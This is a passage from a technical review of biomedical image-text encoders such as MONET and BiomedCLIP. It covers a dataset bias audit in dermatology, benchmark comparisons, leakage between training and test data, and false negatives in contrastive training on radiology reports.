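The average over many concepts is more stable, so the test would probably have revealed a large overall gap. But the average cannot show that MONET recognises each concept equally well on all skin tones. Erythema (redness), for instance, is harder to see on dark skin, and a failure on that concept alone would hardly change the average. The result also applies only to ordinary photographs, because the developers knew of no public dermoscopic dataset with a wide range of skin tones.

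### Auditing the ISIC archive

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive holds more than 70,000 dermoscopic images, which researchers commonly use to train skin cancer models. If an irrelevant feature often accompanies one diagnosis in these images, a model can learn to rely on that feature instead of signs of the disease.

MONET's developers looked for such features by comparing 10,091 malignant images with 61,151 benign ones. They averaged the embeddings in each group and calculated, for each concept c,

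$$d_c=(m_{\text{malignant}}-m_{\text{benign}})\cdot t_c$$

where the two m's are the average image embeddings and $t_c$ is the embedding of the concept prompt. A positive value means that the concept is more prominent in the malignant images.

The highest values were for ulcer, erosion, warty, pinkish and blue. Ulcers and erosions are real signs of skin cancer. The strongest concept at the benign end was "orange sticker". Dermatologists had used these stickers to mark lesions, mostly in children, whose lesions are usually harmless. A model trained on the archive could learn that a sticker means "benign" and then miss a cancer with a sticker next to it.

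MONET also found images with purple pen marks, which doctors often draw around lesions they biopsy. A model could learn to associate the ink with cancer. But purple ink was not among the five concepts most associated with malignancy, so the audit is better evidence of a problem with stickers than with pen marks.

The developers then compared images from two hospitals. Redness was associated with benign lesions in Vienna and with malignant ones in Barcelona. A classifier trained on the Vienna images had an AUROC of 0.885 on other images from Vienna but 0.707 on those from Barcelona. In one cluster of reddish Barcelona images, it labelled 55 of 74 cancers as benign. These results are consistent with the classifier having learned to treat redness as a sign that a lesion is benign, but proving this would require changing the colour of the images and checking whether the predictions change.

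The developers tested the method on classifiers they had trained on data with a planted bias, such as crusts appearing only on malignant lesions, so that the correct answer was known. Over 100 trials, the audit ranked a correct concept first in 59% and among the top three in 89%. Using CLIP instead of MONET lowered these figures to 27% and 66%. The scoring was generous, because a trial counted as a success if a correct concept appeared on the list for at least one of about 20 groups of images.

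Other researchers now use MONET's scores as data. The skin-image dataset MILK10k, for example, includes concept scores produced by MONET. A model trained on such scores may also learn MONET's mistakes.

### Comparisons with newer dermatology encoders

A group at Monash University has released three newer encoders and compared each with MONET. The group trained DermLIP on Derm1M, a collection of skin images with text from videos, articles, forums and teaching materials. Derm1M has 1,029,761 image-text pairs but only 403,563 images, because most appear with two or three versions of the text. *MAKE* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the same images but split each caption into shorter texts and trained the encoder to match each image with all of them, which avoids the 77-token limit. *DermFM-Zero* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) first trained an image encoder on 3 million images without text,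 then trained on about 1 million image-text pairs, more than half of them from private clinics.

MONET has stayed close to DermLIP and MAKE on concept scoring, the task it was built for. Average AUROC across SkinCon and the dermoscopic Derm7pt dataset was 0.646 for BiomedCLIP, 0.720 for MONET, 0.731 for DermLIP and 0.737 for MAKE. DermLIP's small lead over MONET came entirely from SkinCon. DermLIP also found rulers and nails more reliably in the ISIC archive, although that comparison covered only the top ten images for each. DermFM-Zero has a clearer lead over MONET on some dermoscopic features. In searches for "pigment network", 94% of DermFM-Zero's first 50 images were correct, compared with 80% of MONET's.

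The differences are much larger in zero-shot diagnosis. The table shows balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers in each class averaged across classes, from the DermFM-Zero study.

| Test set | Chance | BiomedCLIP | MONET | DermLIP | MAKE | DermFM-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000, 7 classes | 14% | 22.8% | 33.4% | 51.2% | 55.7% | 74.4% |
| PAD-UFES-20, 6 classes | 17% | 44.1% | 44.6% | 50.6% | 60.8% | 74.3% |
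| DAFFODIL, 5 classes | 20% | 59.5% | 73.7% | 73.7% | 78.7% | 89.3% |
| SNU, 134 classes | 0.7% | 9.6% | 15.0% | 24.3% | 32.2% | 45.2% |

The ranking of the older models can depend on the measure used. On HAM10000, Yan and colleagues reported a plain accuracy of 63% for BiomedCLIP and 30% for MONET. Most images in that dataset show ordinary moles, so a model can score well by choosing "mole" too often. MONET ranks higher on balanced accuracy, which removes that advantage.

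MONET does not always beat the general CLIP model. In the preprint, a simple classifier predicted malignancy better from MONET's concept scores than from CLIP's. In the DermFM-Zero study, however, CLIP's scores gave an AUROC of 0.805 and MONET's 0.786, possibly because that study left out inflammatory and other non-tumour conditions. For melanoma in dermoscopic images, MONET was ahead, with 0.811 against 0.757.

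For a retriever, the most relevant test is SkinCAP, with 3,989 skin images and expert-written descriptions. Chance level for Recall@50 is about 1.3%.

| Encoder | Image-to-text R@50 | Text-to-image R@50 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 23.5% | 18.6% |
| BiomedCLIP | 34.3% | 33.0% |
| MONET | 33.8% | 34.9% |
| DermLIP, basic version | 36.3% | 35.7% |
| DermLIP, specialised encoders | 43.3% | 46.2% |
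| MAKE | 44.4% | 44.2% |
| DermFM-Zero | 62.3% | 58.6% |

The DermFM-Zero figures come from a separate run, in which MONET scored somewhat higher, at about 38.5% and 36.0%. MONET and BiomedCLIP score almost the same, even though BiomedCLIP's training data included few skin images. MONET's specialisation improved its concept scores but gave it little or no advantage in finding the right description.

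More data from the same kinds of sources did not help much on unfamiliar text either. On 9,806 pairs held out from Derm1M, the basic DermLIP had an image-to-text Recall@10 of 40.7%, against 12.9% for MONET. On SkinCAP, which comes from elsewhere, most of that lead disappeared, and the figures were 15.7% and 14.2%. The better version of DermLIP, which used an image encoder already trained on skin images and a biomedical text encoder that accepts 256 tokens, led MONET by about six points on SkinCAP.

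Repetition in Derm1M may be part of the problem. Wermelinger and colleagues found that 378,678 of its 423,016 captions were not unique, and that one caption appeared 2,945 times. MAKE trained in batches of 2,048, so if its data had the same repeats, an average batch would contain about 14 copies of that caption. For each of those 14 images, the other 13 copies would be false negatives. Marini, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models*, also criticise Derm1M because its descriptions often name the type of lesion without describing how it looks. Training on such text does little to teach an encoder the details that distinguish one patient's lesion from another's.

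## Benchmark tests on captions and on different types of imaging

Journal figures come with captions, so a retrieval test can use hundreds of thousands of held-out figure-caption pairs without anyone having to judge the results.

### BiomedCLIP on held-back captions

Zhang and colleagues ran this test on the 725,739 pairs they held out from PMC-15M. BiomedCLIP ranked the correct match first in more than 56% of searches and among the first five in more than 77%. Random guessing would rank it first in 0.00014% of searches. OpenAI's CLIP did poorly, and PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on about 80,000 radiology figures, did even worse. Zhang and colleagues point out that radiology is only a small part of the biomedical literature, and that training on a small dataset can make a model lose what it learned earlier.

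On the roughly 13,600 validation pairs, BiomedCLIP's R@1 was 82.9%. The score is higher because the encoder has about 1/53 as many wrong answers to choose from, not because it is better at matching these pairs. Suppose the validation pairs were a random sample of the larger set. If the correct caption ranked third in the larger set, each of the two wrong captions ahead of it would have about a 1 in 53 chance of being in the sample, so the correct caption would rank first there about 96% of the time.

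In the large test, about 21% of searches ranked the correct match second to fifth. Nearly all of these matches would rank first in the small collection, raising R@1 from 56% to about 76%. Lower-ranked matches could account for the rest of the difference, since even a caption ranked 50th in the large test would rank first in the small collection about 40% of the time. The two scores are therefore consistent with the same retrieval ability, and R@1 will usually fall as a hospital adds reports to its collection.

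Test and training figures may also have come from the same articles. Zhang and colleagues do not mention keeping each article's figures together in the split. The articles average about five figures, and roughly nine in ten pairs went into training. If the split was random, almost every test figure from a typical article had another figure from that article in the training set, perhaps with the same patient, staining or caption vocabulary.

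### PMC-CLIP on radiology figures

Lin and colleagues compared PMC-CLIP's scores on the 2,000 radiology pairs from ROCO with published results for other models, including M3AE and ARL, two medical models trained on other ROCO pairs.

| Model | Image-to-text R@1 | Image-to-text R@10 | Text-to-image R@1 | Text-to-image R@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT (general images) | 11.9% | 43.2% | 9.8% | 41.4% |
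| M3AE | 19.1% | 61.2% | 19.1% | 61.4% |
| ARL | 23.5% | 62.1% | 23.5% | 63.0% |
| PMC-CLIP | 31.4% | 71.9% | 28.0% | 69.7% |

PMC-CLIP led without training on ROCO, but it trained on about seven times as many pairs as M3AE or ARL, so its lead does not show that its design was better. The comparison of training sets cannot settle this either, because of the duplicated ROCO and MedICaT scores described earlier.

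PMC-CLIP's 31.4% among 2,000 pairs is hard to compare with BiomedCLIP's 56% among 725,739 because the test sets differ in material as well as size. In a broad collection, an encoder can rule out most wrong captions for a CT image because they describe charts, cells or gels. In ROCO, every caption describes a radiology image, and many must be about similar scans. Correcting the scores for chance would not remove this difference.

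Testing BiomedCLIP on ROCO would not give a fair comparison, because both draw on PubMed Central and BiomedCLIP was probably trained on many of the test pairs.

### Figures published after training

Testing on newer papers avoids this problem. *BioLoom* introduces a test set of 15,000 figures from papers released in 2026, 1,000 from each of 15 fields. BiomedCLIP was trained on articles from June 2022 or earlier, but it ranked the correct original caption first for 69.8% of the figures. Sun and colleagues found a similar 73.3% on 1,000 pairs from 2025 articles, after adding sentences from the article to each caption. BiomedCLIP's high caption scores are therefore not just a result of memorising figures.

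The *BioLoom* comparison also includes OpenCLIP, a general-purpose model; MedSigLIP, Google's medical encoder; and BMC-CLIP, from the team that built BIOMEDICA. The table gives R@1 on the original captions, averaged over the two search directions. Each search covered all 15,000 candidates.

| Field | OpenCLIP | MedSigLIP | PMC-CLIP | BMC-CLIP | BiomedCLIP | BioLoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
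| Radiology | 13.3% | 22.2% | 26.8% | 48.7% | 69.4% | 80.5% |
| Histology | 16.3% | 7.8% | 5.9% | 51.1% | 77.3% | 84.9% |
| Cell biology | 27.5% | 6.9% | 0.8% | 55.7% | 73.3% | 82.2% |
| Ophthalmology | 19.4% | 9.7% | 6.6% | 44.4% | 66.0% | 76.4% |
| Surgery | 23.2% | 20.2% | 7.3% | 52.5% | 60.0% | 72.8% |
| Dermatology | 14.5% | 13.9% | 4.5% | 43.3% | 55.1% | 69.5% |

PMC-CLIP's low scores outside radiology are partly due to the choice of test. It was trained on single medical panels, whereas 72% of these test figures have several panels and more than a quarter contain only charts or diagrams. BiomedCLIP was trained on whole figures of this kind.

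OpenCLIP's scores suggest that some matches need little medical knowledge. It scored highest, at about 36%, on figures from fields such as plant science and physiology, and lowest in radiology. CLIP-type encoders can recognise printed words, so OpenCLIP may be matching axis labels and panel titles to the caption. BiomedCLIP can do the same, but this cannot explain its whole score, because it did about as well in radiology, where OpenCLIP scored lowest, as it did overall.

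*BioLoom* also tested a shorter caption for each figure, written by a Gemini model and averaging 18 words instead of 95. With these captions, BiomedCLIP's image-to-text R@1 fell from 69.8% to 51.7% and its text-to-image R@1 from 69.1% to 41.1%. A short description leaves out details that identify a particular figure, and a doctor's search phrase would usually be even shorter.

In image-to-text search, BioLoom led BiomedCLIP by 15 points on the short captions and 9 points on the original ones. The lead may be larger on the short captions because the same Gemini model wrote both them and the panel descriptions in BioLoom's training data, so their style resembled its training text. The lead on the original captions is the fairer measure.

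Part of BioLoom's improvement comes from a loss designed to reduce false negatives, such as the caption of a neighbouring panel. The loss has two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{mask}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{rel}}$$

The first part is the usual contrastive loss, except that other text from the same article no longer counts as a wrong match. The second gives a small reward for placing an image near text about other parts of its figure. In a version whose image encoder started from random weights, this raised average R@1 on the short captions from 49.7% to 57.1%. Zero-shot accuracy rose by only 1.3 points.

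### Captions from outside journals

Scores fall sharply when the text does not come from journals. BioMedFlickr contains 7,185 biomedical pictures and their captions from the photo-sharing site Flickr. In the *BioLoom* comparison, BiomedCLIP's image-to-text R@1 on this set was 4.8%, even though there were half as many candidates as in the test on new papers. PMC-CLIP scored 2.0%, MedSigLIP 3.6% and BioLoom 9.7%.

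Vague captions explain some of the drop. One caption in BioMedFlickr belongs to 67 different pictures. *BioLoom* counted any picture with an identical caption as correct, but still counted captions with the same meaning and different wording as wrong. The correct caption was among BiomedCLIP's first 100 results for 35.5% of the pictures, compared with 1.4% by chance, so the encoder still narrows the search.

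Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Biomedical Vision-Language Expertise*, used two other collections: BookSet, which has captions from ten academic textbooks, and a subset of MedTrinity-25M, whose descriptions are largely machine-written. They compared nine existing encoders with their own, MMKD-CLIP. They first trained MMKD-CLIP on 2.9 million image-text pairs from journals, then used distillation to teach it to imitate the embeddings that the nine encoders produced for those pairs. The table gives image-to-text results.

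| Encoder | BookSet R@1 | BookSet R@50 | MedTrinity R@1 | MedTrinity R@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-CLIP | 2.8% | 27.7% | 0.5% | 12.7% |
| BMC-CLIP | 3.6% | 24.9% | 0.9% | 14.2% |
| BiomedCLIP | 5.8% | 38.0% | 0.6% | 15.1% |
| MMKD-CLIP | 8.5% | 45.5% | 0.4% | 16.6% |

Distillation helped on BookSet, but less consistently than Wang and colleagues suggest. They write that MMKD-CLIP outperforms all its teachers, but one teacher, GenMedClip, had a higher BookSet R@50, at 50.5%. On MedTrinity, every encoder put the correct text first in less than 1% of searches, and the confidence intervals for BiomedCLIP and MMKD-CLIP overlap.

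The two collections are probably similar in size. MedCLIP, the weakest of the nine teachers, had an R@50 of about 1% on both, which is what guessing would give with around 5,000 candidates. Size is therefore unlikely to explain BiomedCLIP's drop from 38.0% to 15.1%. The cause could be less familiar images or machine-written descriptions that fit many images equally well. If it is the descriptions, some results counted as wrong would be medically correct.

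### Finding the caption or recognising the disease

A retriever for medical reports needs to recognise what is wrong with the patient, but an encoder can match an image to its caption without doing so. *PhenoLIP* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities on the same images. Its test set, PhenoBench, has 7,819 image-caption pairs taken from journals and checked by clinical experts. Each pair is linked to one or more of 1,187 phenotypes (observable signs of disease, such as a cataract). For each image, the encoders had to retrieve the caption in one test and the name of the phenotype in the other.

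| Encoder | Caption R@10 | Phenotype R@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.1% | About 0.8% |
| OpenCLIP | 10.7% | 2.9% |
| BiomedCLIP | 32.9% | 3.7% |
| PMC-CLIP | 40.0% | 7.2% |
| BMC-CLIP | 40.5% | 8.1% |
| PhenoLIP | 63.3% | 13.8% |

BiomedCLIP found the right caption three times as often as the general OpenCLIP but was hardly better at naming the phenotype. This may be because a caption offers many clues besides the disease, such as the type of scan, the part of the body and the patient's age, which a phenotype's name alone does not. Unfamiliar material is unlikely to be the reason, because the test figures come from the archive BiomedCLIP trained on.

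The model that outperforms BiomedCLIP here may not be the original PMC-CLIP. Liang and colleagues list PMC-CLIP with its original ResNet-50 image encoder in their classification results but with a larger Vision Transformer in these retrieval results. Other results for PMC-CLIP are also hard to reconcile. It scored no better than chance among the 1,000 captions that Sun and colleagues used, yet it found about 5% of the original captions among 15,000 in the *BioLoom* comparison. A technical fault in one of the tests seems more likely than such a large difference in ability.

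PhenoLIP's lead partly reflects its training data. Liang and colleagues kept the test articles out of training but prepared the training and test pairs in much the same way. They also started from BiomedCLIP's image encoder. Training it further on their phenotype data alone gave a caption R@10 of 53.4%. About two thirds of the improvement over BiomedCLIP therefore came before they added knowledge about diseases, their main innovation.

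### Results by type of imaging

Zero-shot classification shows more directly which types of image the encoders handle well. *BioLoom* reports results on 67 tasks from 43 datasets, grouped into ten fields. AUROC is the most useful measure for comparing fields because guessing gives 0.5 however many classes there are. The table omits two laboratory microscopy fields, but its average includes them. MedPMC-CLIP is the encoder that Kim and colleagues trained on filtered journal figures.

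| Field | PMC-CLIP | BiomedCLIP | BMC-CLIP | MedSigLIP | MedPMC-CLIP | BioLoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types of microscope image | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Tissue samples | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Surgery and endoscopy | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Radiology | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Eye images | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
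| Microbes and parasites | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Skin images | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Single cells | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Average of ten fields | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

PMC-CLIP and BiomedCLIP are best at identifying the type of microscope image, including the kind of microscope and the stain, and worst at distinguishing similar objects within one type, such as different blood cells. BiomedCLIP's accuracy on single cells was 11.2%, below the 13.8% expected from guessing. This is a serious weakness for a retriever, because the reports in a hospital's chest X-ray collection all belong to the same type of image and differ only in finer details.

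The weakness on single cells does not mean that journals lack suitable images. MedPMC-CLIP was trained on the same archive and scored 0.76, while BMC-CLIP, which differs mainly in its training pairs, scored only 0.59. On Kim and colleagues' own 26 benchmarks, MedPMC-CLIP beat BMC-CLIP in 10 of 11 specialties.

Caption tests are a poor guide to how well an encoder recognises what medical images show. MedSigLIP was far behind BiomedCLIP in finding journal captions, with an image-to-text R@1 of 19.9% against 69.8%, but ahead of it on radiology, eye, skin, microbe and single-cell images. Choosing between them by caption score would therefore mean picking the worse encoder for these fields. The caption test also puts MedSigLIP at a disadvantage, because MedSigLIP accepts less text than BiomedCLIP.

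Differences between encoders of similar strength are less reliable. On eye images, BMC-CLIP had a higher accuracy than BiomedCLIP in the *BioLoom* comparison (46.4% against 38.3%) but a lower AUROC. In tests by Liang and colleagues, which used only two eye datasets, BiomedCLIP was more accurate (40.2% against 26.2%). Wang and colleagues also found that BiomedCLIP came first on individual pathology and endoscopy datasets but dropped considerably when they averaged over all datasets of the same type, so a result on one dataset is weak evidence about a whole specialty.

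Tests that train a classifier on labelled images are even less informative about retrieval. Liang and colleagues froze each image encoder and trained a simple classifier on its embeddings. With all the training labels, average accuracy over seven datasets was 72.7% for BiomedCLIP, 73.5% for the general OpenCLIP and 75.2% for PhenoLIP. But in zero-shot classification, BiomedCLIP scored 27.4% and OpenCLIP 18.2%. Medical training seems to have mostly improved BiomedCLIP's ability to connect images with text, which a trained classifier does not need.

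Some benchmarks also reuse images across their training and test sets. Zhang and colleagues note that the test images in VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images, also appear in its training set with different questions. A model fine-tuned on VQA-RAD can therefore benefit from having seen the images. Images from public datasets can also end up in the encoders' training data, because the articles that describe these datasets usually print samples. This probably affects only a few images per dataset, so it matters less than the overlap in ROCO or PhenoBench.

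Small findings are a problem in most types of imaging. In *MedP-CLIP*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) criticise BiomedCLIP and PMC-CLIP for summarising the whole image without a way to focus on one region. In their collection of 6.4 million medical images, 86.9% of the marked organs and abnormalities covered less than 2% of the image. BiomedCLIP divides its 224-pixel input into 196 patches, so 2% of the image is about four patches. Their encoder accepts a point, box or outline along with the image, so a doctor can indicate the region of interest.

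*A dataset of clinically similar image pairs from citation-linked case reports* describes searches in which the user submits an image with a short text naming the finding of interest. Fine-tuning BiomedCLIP improved these searches more than it improved searches with an image alone.

### CT and MRI scans

A CT or MRI examination is a stack of images, called slices, and a chest CT can have several hundred. PMC-CLIP, BiomedCLIP and MONET take one flat image at a time. To search with a whole scan, a designer has to reduce it to something the encoder accepts, and every method loses information:

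- **Choosing one slice** works only if someone already knows where the abnormality is. In a journal, the author has made that choice.
- **Averaging the embeddings of all slices** dilutes small findings. A nodule visible on 5 of 300 slices affects only one sixtieth of the average.
- **Using the best-matching slice** produces false matches. If each slice had a 1% chance of wrongly matching a report and the slices were independent, 300 slices would give at least one false match 95% of the time. Neighbouring slices look alike, so the real figure would be lower, but it would still rise with the number of slices.

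None of these methods lets the encoder follow a structure from one slice to the next. On a single slice, a blood vessel seen end-on and a small nodule can both look like a round spot. A radiologist scrolls through the scan to see whether the spot continues as a tube. CT slices also contain many more shades of grey than an ordinary image file, so radiologists view the same slice with different contrast settings for lung, soft tissue and bone. An ordinary image file has only one of these settings.

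The benchmark scores for CT and MRI do not measure these losses. In the CT tasks in the *BioLoom* comparison, the model identifies the organ shown in a single image. The CT and MRI images in SLAKE, a question set that Zhang and colleagues used, are also single slices. Wang and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.974 on CT for both BiomedCLIP and PMC-CLIP, but only after training a classifier on labelled images, and most of the tasks again involved recognising organs. An encoder could achieve these results and still miss a small tumour in a full scan. Encoders built for whole scans, such as the one in *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding*, are a more natural choice for retrieving CT reports.

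### Differences between patient groups

The comparisons above group results by dataset or type of imaging, so they cannot show whether an encoder works equally well across sexes, ages or ethnic groups. Among these benchmarks, the exception is dermatology, where MONET's developers compared skin tones. Lin and colleagues expect the balance of the sexes in PMC-OA to limit bias, but they give no separate scores for men and women.

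An audit would need patient details that captions often omit, and enough patients in each group. If R@1 is around 50%, measuring the difference between two groups to within five percentage points takes about 770 searches per group.

Recall@K can also hide an encoder's weaker recognition of disease in one patient group. Suppose a collection has 9,000 reports on adults and 1,000 on children, and the encoder easily distinguishes a child's X-ray from an adult's. A search then has about 1,000 plausible candidates for a child's X-ray and 9,000 for an adult's. Recall@K could be higher for children even if the encoder is worse at recognising their diseases. A fair audit would therefore search collections of equal size for each group.

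## Tests on hospital images and reports

Most retrieval tests so far used published figures and their captions. BiomedCLIP's developers also ran one experiment on private hospital data to test how well the encoder matches X-rays to other X-rays.

### Matching hospital X-rays to published ones

The 980 chest X-rays mentioned earlier came from Providence, a US hospital group. Zhang and colleagues used BiomedCLIP to find the most similar published image for each X-ray. They checked the matches by running CheXbert, a program that labels findings in radiology reports, on the Providence reports and the published images' captions.

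Recall here is the share of Providence X-rays with a given finding whose published match also had it. BiomedCLIP's recall was 88.8% for lung opacity (a white or hazy area) and 95.0% for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung). Overall, the labels of the X-rays and their matches agreed much better with BiomedCLIP than with CLIP or PLIP, an encoder for tissue images. But for an enlarged heart, BiomedCLIP's recall was lower than CLIP's.

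Captions may leave out some of a patient's conditions, and Zhang and colleagues counted a finding as absent if the caption did not mention it. A published X-ray that showed an enlarged heart therefore counted as a mismatch if its caption described only pneumonia. CheXbert may also misread captions, because it was made for reports. But these problems affect CLIP's matches too, so they do not explain why CLIP did better.

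The search pool also favoured BiomedCLIP. Zhang and colleagues used the model to find 100,000 images in PMC-15M that resembled hospital X-rays, then kept the 10,000 whose captions it scored as most similar to the image. This removed the images it had most trouble matching to their text. BiomedCLIP had also been trained on most of the pairs in PMC-15M. A hospital cannot discard the reports that are hard to match, so the recall figures are probably too optimistic for an ordinary archive.

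BiomedCLIP had a much smaller advantage over CLIP in a broader comparison. *Prototype-Enhanced Confidence Modeling for Cross-Modal Medical Image-Report Retrieval* (Gowda, Jin and Wagner, 2025) combined four public datasets with more than 1.6 million images in 185 classes. The most similar image had the right class in 59.4% of searches with BiomedCLIP and 57.1% with CLIP. When every class counted equally, the figures fell to 24.0% and 22.2%, so both encoders did poorly on rare classes.

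### Searching for the report itself

BiomedCLIP matches X-rays to their reports only slightly better than chance. Sun and colleagues tested this on 1,000 image-report pairs from MIMIC-CXR. Their test on journal captions, described earlier, also had 1,000 candidates, so the results are directly comparable. The table gives image-to-text results and includes BMC-LongCLIP, their encoder for long captions.

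| Encoder | Captions R@1 | Captions R@10 | Reports R@1 | Reports R@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| PMC-CLIP | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| BMC-CLIP | 40.8% | 68.4% | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| BiomedCLIP | 73.3% | 93.7% | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| BMC-LongCLIP | 80.8% | 93.5% | 2.5% | 14.2% |

BiomedCLIP ranked the right caption first 733 times and the right report first six times. Baghbanzadeh and colleagues also found low scores on MIMIC-CXR, where BiomedCLIP had an image-to-text Recall@10 of 2.2% and Recall@50 of 6.7%.

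The cause is mainly the training data rather than the encoder's design. Elallaf and colleagues trained a CLIP-type model on MIMIC-CXR with the same types of image and text encoder as BiomedCLIP and the same 224-pixel image size. It ranked the right report first in 14.3% of searches, even though the paper's chance figures imply that it searched a larger collection of about 1,800 reports. However, this model was trained and tested on data from the same source, so it may have learned the habits of particular radiologists and could score lower at another hospital.

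Reports are also harder to tell apart than captions. In *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions*, Durugöl, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare a report to a checklist with dozens of findings, many of them negative. In CT-RATE, a public set of chest CT scans with reports, they found that 59% of the sentences in the validation reports appeared word for word in at least 50 training reports. Such sentences do little to identify the patient. The abnormality that distinguishes a patient may take up one sentence of the report and a tiny part of the scan.

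### False negatives among similar reports

Standard wording also causes a problem in training. In the worked example earlier, an image had a similarity of 0.8 with its own text and 0.5 and 0.2 with two others, and the correct text got a probability of 0.95. Suppose that the second text is now another patient's near-identical report, with a similarity of 0.78. At the same temperature of 0.1, the calculation becomes:

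| Report | Similarity | e to the power of similarity/τ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's own | 0.80 | 2,981 | 0.55 |
| Near-identical, another patient's | 0.78 | 2,441 | 0.45 |
| Unrelated | 0.20 | 7 | 0.001 |

The loss rises from 0.05 to 0.60, although the encoder has made no error. Training pushes away each text it treats as a mismatch in proportion to that text's probability, so it pushes away this report, a false negative, more than nine times as hard as the text it replaced.

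If m reports in a batch fit an image equally well, an encoder that uses only medical content can give each of them a probability of at most 1/m, so its loss cannot fall below log m. The loss can go lower only if the encoder uses something else to identify the patient's own report, such as its phrasing or a tube visible in the X-ray.

Gao, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining*, counted false negatives in batches of 128 from MIMIC-CXR. The sentence "No lung opacity" also fitted an average of 85 of the other 127 images, while "Lung opacity" fitted about 14 and "fracture" about two. For "No lung opacity", guessing gives a loss of log 128, or 4.85, and perfect medical knowledge gives about 4.45. A model can reduce the loss further only by using irrelevant details.

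This damaged the encoders they trained. With whole reports, zero-shot AUROC on 14 labels peaked at 0.661 and then fell to 0.601, while the training loss kept improving. A classifier with the same image network, trained on labels, did not decline in this way. Gao and colleagues also checked which part of an X-ray the encoder matched to descriptions of an enlarged heart. The best-matching point was in the right place in 39.4% of cases when AUROC peaked and in 21.3% at the end of training, as the best matches shifted towards markers and medical devices.

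Standard training failed completely with batches of 1,024. Zhang and colleagues had trained BiomedCLIP successfully with batches of about 4,000, probably because journal captions are more specific to their images. A developer who reused BiomedCLIP's settings on hospital reports could get an encoder that has learned almost nothing.

Gao and colleagues tested whether repeated facts alone could cause these failures. They made artificial images of cubes, a sphere and a cylinder, paired with "reports" that listed the objects' colours, sizes and materials. Both failures occurred again, without any medical language or X-rays.

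Their correction, CorLIP, treats every text in the batch as correct if its facts agree with the image. It replaces the single right answer with a target for each image i and text j:

$$q_{ij}=\frac{C_{ij}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N}C_{il}}$$

For a single sentence, $C_{ij}$ is 1 if its facts agree with the image and 0 otherwise. For a whole report, it is the share of facts that agree. The sum runs over all N texts in the batch. In the example above, both fitting reports would get a target of 0.5. The encoder's probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 would then be nearly right, and training would bring them slightly closer together.

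| Training text | Target | Best AUROC | Final AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reports | Standard | 0.661 | 0.601 |
| Single sentences | Standard | 0.682 | 0.665 |
| Whole reports | Corrected | 0.773 | 0.754 |
| Single sentences | Corrected | 0.816 | 0.814 |

The corrected scores in the table are somewhat inflated because the correction used 13 CheXbert findings and the test labels cover almost the same findings. A version with 30 findings reached only 0.758 on this test. But on VinDr, a separate dataset with 28 labels, it scored 0.873, compared with 0.831 for standard training on sentences.

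The 13-finding list does not record sides, so the correction treats fluid around the left lung and fluid around the right lung as the same. A very detailed list would distinguish them, but few texts would then agree completely and most false negatives would remain. *Large-scale and Fine-grained Vision-language Pre-training for Enhanced CT Image Understanding* (2025) describes matching scans and reports organ by organ, a finer division that created more false negatives because so many individual organs are normal.

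Gao and colleagues measured classification and localisation, not report retrieval. Exact-match Recall@K might fall after the correction, because the encoder no longer learns the incidental details that identify a patient's own report.

### Fine-tuning BiomedCLIP on chest X-rays

A hospital could also train BiomedCLIP further on reports. Liang, Rajaraman and colleagues (2026, not the PhenoLIP team) tried this at the US National Institutes of Health in *Multi-task Cross-modal Learning for Chest X-ray Image Retrieval*. They used 3,955 frontal X-rays with reports from Open-i, a public collection, and set aside 200 normal and 200 abnormal cases for testing.

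In early experiments, further training with the contrastive loss alone did not help and sometimes made results worse. They therefore froze all but the last layer of each encoder and combined three losses:

$$L=0.69\,L_{\text{binary}}+1.97\,L_{\text{category}}+0.46\,L_{\text{contrastive}}$$

The binary loss trains the model to classify each case as normal or abnormal. The category loss, a supervised contrastive loss, pulls together the embeddings of all normal cases in a batch and does the same for all abnormal cases. The contrastive loss is the usual one for matching images with reports. An automated search set the loss weights.

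| Search | BiomedCLIP | After fine-tuning | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-to-text, R@1 | 94.8% | 93.8% | 83.8% |
| Image-to-text, R@10 | 98.8% | 99.0% | 96.8% |
| Text-to-image, R@1 | 56.3% | 63.0% | 94.0% |
| Text-to-image, R@10 | 85.5% | 92.5% | 100% |

Fine-tuning raised R@1 by 6.7 points in text-to-image search but lowered it by one point, or four queries, in image-to-text search. CLIP, which had no medical training, did far better than both versions in text-to-image search.

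These scores do not measure ordinary cross-modal retrieval, because Liang and colleagues stored one embedding per case, the average of its image and report embeddings. An X-ray used as a query was therefore already half of the entry it had to find. If an encoder had learned no connection between images and text, so that every image embedding was at right angles to every report embedding, the query would still have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with its own entry. Another patient's entry would score only 0.64, even if that patient's X-ray had a similarity of 0.9 with the query. The encoder would find the right case without matching the image to the report. This probably explains how BiomedCLIP scored 94.8% here and 0.6% in the test by Sun and colleagues. A hospital searching with a new patient's X-ray would not get this benefit, because that X-ray would not yet be in the index.

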